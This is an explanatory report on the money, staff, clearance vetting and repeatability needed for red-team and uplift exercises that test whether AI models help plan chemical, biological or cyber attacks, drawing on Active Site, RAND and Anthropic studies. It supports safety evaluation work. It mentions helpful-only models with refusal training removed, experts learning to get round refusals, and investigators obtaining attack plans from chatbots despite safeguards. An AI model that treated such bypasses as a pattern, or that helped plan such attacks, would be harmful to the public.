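# Cost, staffing and repeatability of multi-specialist AI red-team exercises

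## What is a multi-specialist AI red-team exercise?

In a multi-specialist AI red-team exercise, experts from several fields work together on one scenario to test whether an AI model helps them plan a harm that crosses those fields. A team might combine specialists in cyber security, chemistry, biology and operations. Developers and governments want such tests to help them decide whether to release each powerful new model as it stands, add safeguards or hold it back.

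Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs act as an adversary would. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the research organisation RAND ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to assess the security of classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues think AI developers, who adopted the term much later, narrowed it to a search for flaws in individual models. They want multifunctional teams instead, arguing that engineers, policy experts and domain specialists notice different failures. They are concerned with more than weapons, but a multi-specialist exercise applies much the same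 idea to deliberate misuse.

### Three ways of testing for misuse

Developers test for misuse mainly through automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

An automated evaluation is a test that a computer runs and scores with little or no human work per model. Many are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about laboratory know-how. Others are more like research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and the answers come from 21 unpublished results by seven academics. Automated tests are easy to repeat and cover a lot of ground, but Zhang points out that they capture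 little of the back-and-forth a real person would have with a model while misusing it.

These tests also become less useful as models improve. In June 2026 Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards). Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the virology test, and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 0.57. Human experts had averaged 0.221. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules out a risk. Both models scored more than twice the experts' average, so the virology test can no longer rule out much.

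In expert red teaming, specialists use the model as an adversary would and judge how much it helped them. Developers rely heavily on these judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, concluded that Anthropic's decision about novel chemical and biological weapons depended mostly on what people found in red teaming. But an expert can report that a model was useful without knowing how much they could have done in the same time with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely including such a baseline.

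That difference is what the word uplift refers to: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they could use. An uplift study measures it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

so that U = 1 means no uplift. If the people without the model score zero and the others do not, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made possible something its users could not do at all. They also recommend testing the model alone. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that teams without the model average 20 points out of 100, teams with it 50, and the model by itself 60. Uplift is then 2.5, but the teams did worse than the model would have done unaided, which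 suggests that the people were mostly getting in its way.

Uplift studies vary in size and in whom they recruit. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, each working independently. Zhang describes a trial of novices' biosecurity knowledge in which those with access to several models were about four times as accurate as those limited to ordinary internet search. Both studies cover a single field. A multi-specialist exercise is expert red teaming if one team works with the model, and becomes an uplift study only if a comparable team attempts the same scenario without it.

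### Why some harms call for a joint team

A plan that draws on several fields can fail or succeed at the step where work passes from one field to another. Suppose a developer asks a panel of chemists to assess the chemistry in a scenario and a separate panel of planners to assess the logistics. The chemists rate their part feasible, assuming somebody can supply what they need. The planners rate supply as easy because nobody has shown them what the chemists need. Both judgments are sensible, but the plan may still be hopeless. A chemist could also make the opposite mistake and mark a step as a dead end when a planner at the same table would have seen a way round it that didn't involve chemistry.

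A panel working alone estimates the chance that its own step succeeds, but whether the plan succeeds depends on the chance that each step works given what the previous specialist handed over. If four independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 41% chance. If the output of one step cuts the next step's chance to 10%, the plan's chance drops to about 5%, although the separate panels would still report 80% for each step.

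Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), an early account of work with biosecurity experts, notes that causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information strung together, rather than a single harmful-sounding answer. In the Mythos 5 results, chemical red-teamers valued the model partly for practical planning that a scientific expert would tend to miss. Anthropic also said that one of the model's main weaknesses was overlooking how errors compound across a long programme of work. Both the help and the failures therefore lay partly between specialties. This evidence is indirect, and a proper test would give the same scenario to a joint team and to separate panels and compare their verdicts.

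Including specialists also makes the results harder to interpret. A team with a biologist has less need of a model's knowledge of biology, so its uplift may look small compared with what a lone amateur would gain. Anthropic's risk thresholds reflect this difference. One covers people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons, and the other covers a well-resourced team that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists to develop a new weapon. A joint exercise is mainly informative about the well-resourced team.

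### An exercise from start to finish

A hypothetical example illustrates the stages. A developer asks a team of five to test a model that it hopes to release. The team has a cyber security specialist, a chemist, a biologist, a logistics planner and an elicitation specialist. Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. The elicitation specialist knows a great deal about prompts, tools and long working sessions with models, but has no particular knowledge of weapons.

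The developer and its advisers begin with the scenario. In its 2023 project, Anthropic and its experts first settled what kind of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to matter. The organisers must also decide which adversary the team will play, including its budget and deadline, because nobody can grade the team's plan fairly without them. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes of the adversary in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers' published policies vary in how precisely they describe the adversary. The company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them.

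When the real task is too dangerous to attempt, organisers can substitute a safer one that draws on similar skills. Anthropic has done this with a tabletop exercise (planning on paper, with no laboratory work) in which biologists design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a substitute does not always predict performance on the real task.

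The next step is to recruit and vet the team. If the scenario involves classified knowledge, some members must be cleared experts, meaning specialists a government has vetted and authorised to see classified information, and there are few of them. The developer also needs graders from the same fields who have no part in the team's work.

The team sets up security before anyone uses the model, because a successful exercise produces a document that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that this kind of work requires trusted third parties and strong information security. The hypothetical team works at one controlled site, keeps its transcripts on isolated storage, and follows a written rule about who may read the assembled plan and who may see only part of it.

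The developer then opens access, usually to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The ordinary version might refuse so often that the team learns little about what the model knows. The helpful-only version is still an imperfect substitute for the final model. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 for its red teaming, did not directly compare it with the final model, and noticed that it still sometimes held back on a small fraction of tasks. The test window runs from testers' first access to a model until the decision or release that their results are meant to inform. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, had 10 business days of access for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Those tests concerned AI research rather than misuse, but a misuse team faces the same kind of limit.

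In the working phase, the five divide the scenario into steps. Each step has one owner. The specialists on either side of a handover own it jointly and must agree that the output from one field is usable in the next. The elicitation specialist moves between them, rephrasing requests and setting up tools. Everyone logs what the model contributed and what they already knew. The work takes many hours. Anthropic's 2023 account describes more than 100 hours of joint work by subject experts and language-model experts, and its biology project took over 150 hours with top biosecurity experts in six months. Skill also matters. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. If the budget allows, a second team of five attempts the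 same scenario with the internet but without a model.

Adjudication means judging what a team produced. Independent experts usually do this with a rubric, a written guide to what each score means. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card includes two rubrics. On the uplift scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means specific information that saves an expert real time, and 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might provide. The feasibility scale runs from 0, for a plan with fundamental errors at several steps, to 3, for one that a motivated expert could carry out without major changes. The experts who built the scenarios for that card also rated them, which is weaker than independent grading, and they sometimes disagreed. Two chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Such disagreement matters for repeatability,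 which is whether the same exercise gives a comparable result when run again with other people or on another model.

Finally, the findings go to whoever decides on release. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their analysis, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. Outside testers are in a more delicate position. METR drafted its own summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The invented team would want the terms for review, editing and sign-off in writing before work begins.

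### What the public record covers

Very little of the public record covers exercises that are joint in this full sense. The closest published design is Anthropic's trial for Mythos 5, which had five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps of their plans, and every plan had critical gaps when stress-tested. This is recognisably the same kind of exercise as the invented one, without the chemist and the cyber specialist. Anthropic calls it an uplift trial but mentions an internet-only group only for the separate trial with chemists, so the teams' reports of uplift are best read as their own estimates. The Mythos 5.1 card, published three months later, does not list a trial with such teams among its evaluations.

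Exercises that pair a specialist with a language-model expert are better documented than those with teams of specialists. Anthropic's crop-disease tabletop paired six biologists with language-model experts for 16 hours in the Mythos 5 round, and five in the Mythos 5.1 round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a larger version in November 2026, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. In both scenarios, most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These exercises show what a model adds when a specialist works with someone who knows how to use it, but they don't include handovers between specialties, and the crop-disease task was defensive.

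The rest of the evidence is less direct. It comes from single-field expert panels, controlled trials with novices or professionals, planning exercises such as RAND's on biological attacks, and government testing. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that US federal investigators developed detailed plans with four commercial chatbots despite their safeguards. This finding is more about safeguards than about uplift.

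The thin public record is weak evidence of how many joint exercises have taken place. Anthropic called the details of its 2023 biology findings highly sensitive, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that many red-teaming campaigns are run in private and leave only a brief summary in a system card. A government that had run a dozen full exercises with cleared experts would have good reason not to publish them. Public figures on cost, staffing and repeatability therefore come mostly from smaller or single-field studies and need adjusting before they apply to a team of five. For example, the price of a panel of biologists leaves out the other specialists and the time the team would spend combining their work.

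## How much money and time does an exercise take?

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI adds to biology, spent $1.9 million on a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. This is the best-documented cost of a large human trial of AI and misuse. The project took four people more than a year. Both figures come from an essay by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026).

The trial was an uplift study in a single field, with novices as participants. No such total seems to be public for a multi-specialist exercise, but the published studies report how many people took part, how long they worked and how organisers scored the results, which is enough for a rough budget.

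### What $1.9 million bought

In the study described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody made anything dangerous. Staff taught laboratory safety and gave everyone a four-hour course on using language models, but offered no help with the science.

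The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (p = 0.76), so the trial found no significant effect on end-to-end success. Model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a sizeable gain.

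Active Site got less certainty for its money than it had planned. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would finish the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Actual success rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Outside experts were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report the survey's forecasts as 12% without models and 27% with them.

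Raising that chance to 90% would have taken roughly 440 people in each group, according to the formula Active Site used for its original plan. In total, that is almost six times the 153 people who took part, and Active Site already had to run morning and afternoon shifts to fit them into the laboratory. A larger pilot would have been cheaper and might have caught problems with the pass marks. On the second day, the organisers added an easier pass mark for the first task because so few people were passing it. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one.

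The total of $1.9 million comes to about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in all, so each hour of a participant's time cost about $84, including staff, laboratory and all other expenses. These averages are a poor guide to what one more participant would have cost, which depends on how much of the total was fixed.

The METR essay compares the trial's cost with that of two biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models. It puts the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million, or about $1,200 for each of its 322 questions, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, at $2.9 million. The trial therefore cost nearly five times as much as the virology test and about a third less than LAB-Bench.

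This comparison somewhat favors the trial. A developer can put the same questions to every new model for little more than the computing cost, whereas Active Site would have to recruit again, because anyone who has spent eight weeks in its laboratory is no longer a novice under its own two-week rule. The author replies that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, so money spent on a benchmark buys only a short period of reassurance. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on how many models a benchmark can clear before it saturates. If a $0.4 million benchmark cleared five models, it would cost $80,000 per model, and a $1.9 million trial would have to inform decisions about 24 models to match it. Active Site's participants could also switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial's result applies to those models together and not to any single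 one.

### Hours and scoring in a planning exercise

Active Site did most of its scoring with instruments, which can count living cells or read a DNA sequence, and comparing the result with a pass mark takes little judgment. A multi-specialist team usually produces a written plan, which experts have to read and argue about. The best guide for that kind of work is an exercise that RAND ran in 2023 and published in January 2024.

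*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) describes 15 teams of three, made up of 27 researchers from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Each team played a malicious group in one of four scenarios and had to write a plan for a biological attack. The suggested team had a strategist, one member with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. This mix makes the study a small-scale joint exercise, although not all the members were specialists in bioterrorism.

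The main comparison used twelve teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that Mouton and colleagues call LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. The internet-only team served as the baseline for both models; giving each model its own baseline would have taken 16 teams. The remaining three teams all had a model and an unusual mix of skills. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and the third was expert in language models but had no background in biology or operations.

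Each member could work on the plan for up to 80 hours within seven calendar weeks. That is two weeks of full-time work, which the teams spread over seven because the researchers had other commitments. If all 45 people had worked the maximum, the total would have been 3,600 hours.

Eight adjudicators then scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The rubric ran from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for one with none. Mouton and colleagues combined the two average scores into a measure of viability,

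V = √(B × O),

where B is biological feasibility and O is operational feasibility. This is a geometric mean, and it penalises plans that are strong in one field and weak in the other. A plan with 3 on both scales gets 3, but a plan with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although both have the same total. One of the LLM A teams shows the effect. It scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which comes to a viability of 2.37. The team had built a good operational plan on mistaken biology, the kind of failure that separate panels can miss.

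The adjudicators used the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. They first scored the plans alone, then met for two days. For each plan, the adjudicator who had given the lowest score explained it, the one who had given the highest replied, and the others added any new points. Everyone then submitted a final score.

Among the 12 main teams, plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and plans made without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and had their normal safeguards, and LLM A in particular refused many detailed questions, so the finding has little bearing on models in 2026. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state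 actor. But twelve teams are too few to establish that, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge in the report that their results could not rule out a risk.

The researchers estimate that their exercise could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. That may be too low, because the required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, which would suggest closer to 20 times as many. Even ten times as many would mean 120 teams and up to 28,800 hours of work.

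An exercise would need that many teams because scores vary widely between teams. The team of language-model experts scored 5.24, the highest of the 15, which Mouton and colleagues attribute mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature rather than to the model. Only four adjudicators scored that plan, outside the two-day meeting, because the team had started late. The two teams with operational experience scored 2.12 and 1.25. These differences are far larger than the difference between teams with and without a model, and averaging them out requires paying for more teams.

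Mouton and colleagues do not give a cost in dollars. At an assumed $200 an hour, 3,600 hours of team time would cost $720,000. Scoring would add $48,000 for 240 hours of work, with eight adjudicators each spending two eight-hour days together (128 hours in total) and an hour beforehand reading each of the 14 plans (112 hours). To reduce the scoring time, Mouton and colleagues suggest that adjudicators work separately and discuss only the plans on which they seriously disagree, because most of their initial scores were already close. But the formal process lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured difference between teams with and without a model. An exercise that skipped the discussion would probably produce higher scores, which could not fairly be compared with RAND's.

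### Expert hours and calendar time

Both studies are large by the standards of early red teaming. Anthropic's 2023 biology project used about 150 hours of expert time, less than a single RAND team was allowed. At $200 an hour, that time would have cost about $30,000. The project lasted six months, so the experts averaged around six hours a week between them. The 150 hours may not include some of the work, such as building a secure interface to the model and developing new quantitative tests based on the experts' knowledge. The experts also had to learn how to get round the model's refusals before they could assess its knowledge.

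| | Active Site, 2025 | RAND, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Laboratory uplift study, one field | Planning exercise, biology and operations | Expert red teaming, one field |
| Participants | 153 novices | 45 researchers in 15 teams | Biosecurity experts, number not published |
| Participants' time | About 22,600 hours | Up to 3,600 hours | More than 150 hours |
| Working period | 8 weeks | 7 weeks | 6 months |
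| Published cost | $1.9 million | None | None |

The working period is only part of the project in each of these cases. Active Site's last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. The chat excerpts in the RAND report date from August and September 2023, and the report came out about four months after that. A developer with an urgent decision could see results well before publication, but would still have to wait for scoring and analysis. Preparation also takes considerable time, even for small studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos with no more than ten participants, and warns that studies like it can take months to plan and run.

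### Fixed and recurring costs

Organisers pay fixed costs once per scenario, however many teams attempt it. Other costs recur with every team, plan or model.

The fixed costs come early and are mostly staff time. Active Site had to design and pilot its tasks, equip a laboratory, get approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and register its methods in advance. It also convened an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who considered the risks of publication and authorised it. For the internet-only group, the organisers had to block every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines, on each device and across the network. RAND wrote four scenarios and built a custom chat interface on a protected network.

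These exercises give little idea of what a classified one would cost, because RAND used no classified information and required no security clearances, and Active Site worked with harmless materials in an ordinary biology laboratory. An exercise with cleared experts would need an approved site and approved computers, and the developer would have to install its model on those computers.

According to the METR essay, most of the cost of a trial like Active Site's is fixed, and adding another model for the same participants is straightforward. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial's eight weeks, and Active Site gave participants access to them. This costs little, but it does not show what a new model adds. To measure that, the organisers would need to pay another group to use only the new model for the full period.

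How much that matters depends on who the participants are. Active Site paid its novices by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, but has not published the rate. If it was $20, the 22,600 hours would have cost about $450,000, roughly a quarter of the total, and the author's description of the costs as mostly fixed would be right. At $200 an hour, a more plausible rate for experts, the same hours would have cost $4.5 million, more than twice the cost of the entire trial. Reusing a scenario would therefore probably save a smaller share of the cost of an expert exercise.

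Reading the transcripts takes time in every exercise, and organisers can easily forget to plan for it. The METR essay mentions how hard it is to search hundreds of pages for the places where a model gave bad advice. Active Site's participants who had access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which implies something like 65,000 prompts over the trial. Reviewing them at one minute each would take almost 1,100 hours. RAND's researchers reviewed all their logs. Both the logs and what the teams said in debriefs indicated that LLM A's users had gone back to the internet because of its refusals.

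Fixed costs also recur eventually. A scenario loses its value once models can handle it easily or its details leak, and organisers who change it must pilot it again. They may need new approval too. Active Site, for example, had to submit every protocol amendment to the ethics board.

Material costs can be fixed or recurring, depending on the field. In a biology trial, participants use up supplies with every attempt. Cyber security can be far more expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber security test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A single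 flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Ten teams working at the same time could share one purchased flaw, which would make it a fixed cost. But responsible organisers would normally report the flaw to the software's maker afterwards, and once the maker had fixed it, they would need to buy another for the next exercise. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself. If so, organisers would not need to buy flaws, but the testers would not know the answer in advance and would have to pay someone to check whatever the model finds.

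### A worked budget

The following budget is illustrative. The limit of 80 hours comes from RAND's exercise, and the other numbers are invented. Ignoring transcript review, the cost of an exercise is

C = F + T × P × H × W + T × S × R × W + M,

where F is the fixed cost of design and facilities, T is the number of teams, P is the number of people in each, H is the hours each person works and W is the hourly rate. S is the number of scorers who read each plan, R is the hours each scorer spends on it, and M is the cost of materials.

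Ten teams of five people, each working 80 hours at $200 an hour, would cost 10 × 5 × 80 × $200 = $800,000. If four scorers each spent six hours on each of the ten plans at the same rate, scoring would add 10 × 4 × 6 × $200 = $48,000. The recurring total would be $848,000, or $84,800 per team, excluding design, facilities and materials. Doubling the hourly rate to $400 would double the total to about $1.7 million.

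If five of the teams have the model and five do not, the exercise is a coarse uplift study. With 12 teams, the smallest difference RAND could detect was about one point on its nine-point scale. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes about four times as many teams, which here means 40 teams and $3.4 million. Testing a second model at the same time would take only five more teams and another $424,000, because the teams without a model can serve as the baseline for both.

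Suppose that design and preparation occupy four people for a year, as at Active Site, and that each person costs $200,000. The first exercise then costs about $1.65 million before facilities and materials. If the same scenario is still usable for the next model and preparation takes a quarter as long, the second costs about $1.05 million, a little over a third less. The organisers still have to pay for 4,000 hours of specialists' time.

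### What grows when a field is added

Adding a sixth specialist to each of the ten teams, such as a radiologist or a finance expert, would cost $160,000 for 80 hours of work per person. The organisers would also need at least one more scorer, at $12,000, because none of the original four can judge the new field. RAND assigned four adjudicators to each of its two fields, and doing the same for the new field would cost $48,000 instead of $12,000.

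Coordination time grows faster than team size. If every member needs to consult every other, a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of six has 15. Suppose each pair spends four hours talking during the exercise. In a team of five, each member spends 16 of their 80 hours in these conversations and has 64 left for specialist work. In a team of six, the conversations take each member 20 hours. Keeping the same 64 hours for specialist work means paying everyone for 84 hours, which costs another $48,000 across the ten teams. If work passed from one person to the next, fewer pairs would need to talk and the cost would rise more slowly.

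| | Teams of five | Teams of six |
|---|---|---|
| Team time at 80 hours each | $800,000 | $960,000 |
| Extra time for coordination | – | $48,000 |
| Scoring | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| Total before design, facilities and materials | $848,000 | $1,068,000 |

With a new field added, the teams are 20% larger and the recurring cost is 26% higher. Fixed costs rise too, because someone from that field has to help write the scenario and test it in a pilot. The field may also need its own safety committee or expensive materials.

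Larger teams are also more likely to lose a member. At Active Site, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, leaving 84%. If experts stayed at the same rate, independently of each other, a team of five would have a 41% chance of finishing with all its members, and a team of six a 34% chance. Experts on a shorter exercise might be more reliable than students giving up a summer. Still, losing the only person who knows a field can leave the team without that expertise, so organisers would have to pay for substitutes or accept some incomplete plans. They would also have to find those substitutes, and the METR essay describes talent, rather than cost, as the main barrier to running more trials.

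## Why is it hard to staff?

Each member of a multi-specialist team needs uncommon expertise, and all of them have to be free at the same time. If the scenario draws on classified knowledge, they also need security clearances, which usually take months to get.

### Where the specialists work

Very few people have world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant field, according to interviews in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on bringing outside experts into the US government during a crisis. Such people are valuable on a joint team because they can translate between specialists. Interviewees thought that specialists from different fields typically need far longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. The 80 hours that RAND allowed each participant also leave little time for this.

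Some of the five positions in the hypothetical team would be easier to fill than others. The US government employs many cyber security specialists, but few of them also know AI well. One interviewee said that people who know both AI and biology have been leaving government, though some remain at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy's laboratories. A logistics planner with military experience may already hold a security clearance, while the elicitation specialist probably works for an AI company and may never have needed one. *Building AI Surge Capacity* places the largest concentration of AI security experts in private companies, but suggests that people who already have clearances are easiest to find at federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE.

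Experts from AI companies often own shares or share options in their employer. US law bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their finances. A government team testing a new model might therefore be unable to use the people who know it best. Agencies can hire through contractors, whose staff generally fall outside those rules, but must then watch for the contractor's commercial interest in the result.

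### How a clearance works

People can't apply for a US security clearance on their own; an agency, or a company with a government contract, has to sponsor them. For jobs in the intelligence agencies, the process starts only after a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The candidate fills out a long form about their life, and investigators check records and interview relatives, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Some agencies add a polygraph or a psychological examination. Officials then decide whether to trust the candidate, considering factors such as foreign contacts and past drug use. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others disregard it after several years.

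The two levels that matter most here are Secret and Top Secret, which reflect how much damage disclosure could do. A clearance makes someone eligible to see information up to its level, but they also need a work-related reason to see it, which officials call a need to know. Agencies keep some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), in compartments that each have their own approval process and list of approved people. A biologist with a Top Secret clearance and access to a compartment on foreign laboratories would need separate approval to open one on computer intrusions, even though both are Top Secret.

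Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance, although agencies can sometimes give non-citizens limited access. *Building AI Surge Capacity* points out that most PhD-level AI specialists in the United States were born abroad. Many of them will have become citizens, but the rule still excludes a large part of the field.

The British system is similar, including its need-to-know limits. An employer or department sponsors the candidate, and a central body, United Kingdom Security Vetting, does most of the checking. The Security Check covers regular access to secret material, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting covers top secret material. Britain puts more weight on residence than on citizenship. It normally asks for about five years in the country for the Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, though some posts are open only to British nationals.

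### How long vetting takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes 243 days on average: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. Secret clearances average 197 days. At both levels, the decision takes longer than the investigation. The figures come from a 2026 presentation to an industry committee by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations.

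Other official figures look much better, mainly because they measure different things. The government-wide figures below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that oversees vetting. The council's "high risk" category includes Top Secret clearances, and its "moderate risk" category includes Secret clearances.

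| Measure | High risk | Moderate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start to finish, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Target for start to finish | 75 days | 40 days |
| Investigation only, all cases, April–June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 | 24 days | 11 days |

The first row excludes the slowest tenth of cases, but a joint team has to wait for the member whose case takes longest. If each of five candidates independently has a one-in-ten chance of being in that slowest tenth, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be.

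The last row is encouraging, but starting work on a preliminary decision does not in itself give someone access to classified information. About 80% of people going through vetting start work this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. Agencies can also grant interim clearances, which save several months, but experts interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity* warned that some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use.

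The trend in clearance times is uncertain. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened from 2022 to 2025. The council's figures then show times for high-risk cases falling from 220 days in July–September 2025 to 148 days two quarters later. The published averages are best treated as rough guides because the underlying records are poor. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a recruitment site, cites a GAO review from December 2025 that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, with a third of it off by more than 20%.

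Even the better clearance times are far too long for a developer with a finished model. METR had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 243 days for a clearance. Experts therefore need their clearances before anyone knows which model they will test. Even cleared experts aren't always available quickly. A vetted person can move within the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) in about two days, but *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes waits of weeks or months for moves between agencies. The intelligence agencies warn applicants that their process averages nine to twelve months and that an existing clearance may not speed it up.

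### When members can't share what they know

Suppose all five members of a team have Top Secret clearances, but the chemist also has access to a compartment of classified material that the others don't. The chemist knows from that material that one step in the team's plan fails in practice. Explaining why would disclose the material, and even saying that the step won't work might reveal too much. The team could spend days on a plan that the chemist knows will fail, or drop it for a reason that the other four can't check. The problem arises at a handover between fields, where a joint exercise should be most informative.

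Organisers could ask the agency that controls each compartment to admit the whole team. This would solve the problem, but it takes extra reviews, and agencies create compartments to limit how many people know something. Organisers could instead appoint a coordinator with access to everything, who would tell the specialists only whether a step is usable. That person would need to understand all five fields, and very few people do. The simplest solution is to write the scenario using only what every member may see, but then the team can't use the secret knowledge that may have been the reason for recruiting cleared experts.

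The graders face the same restrictions. In RAND's 2023 exercise, the adjudicators who gave a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their scores to the rest of the panel. In a classified exercise, they could do that only if everyone in the room had access to the reasons. The executive who decides whether to release a model may not have that access.

### Finding a week when everyone is free

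Experts have other jobs, so organisers would struggle with their calendars even if nothing were classified. The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose each of five specialists is free in a given week with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that all five are free is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the organisers recruit two candidates for each seat, the chance that at least one of the two is free is 3/4, and the chance that they can fill all five seats is (3/4)⁵, or about 24%. In general,

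P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ,

where p is the chance that one candidate is free, k is the number of candidates for each seat and n is the number of seats.

| Candidates per seat | People to recruit | Chance of filling every seat in a given week | Average wait for such a week | Chance of filling every seat for two given weeks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.1% | 32 weeks | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 23.7% | 4.2 weeks | 1.6% |
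| 3 | 15 | 51.3% | 1.9 weeks | 6.5% |

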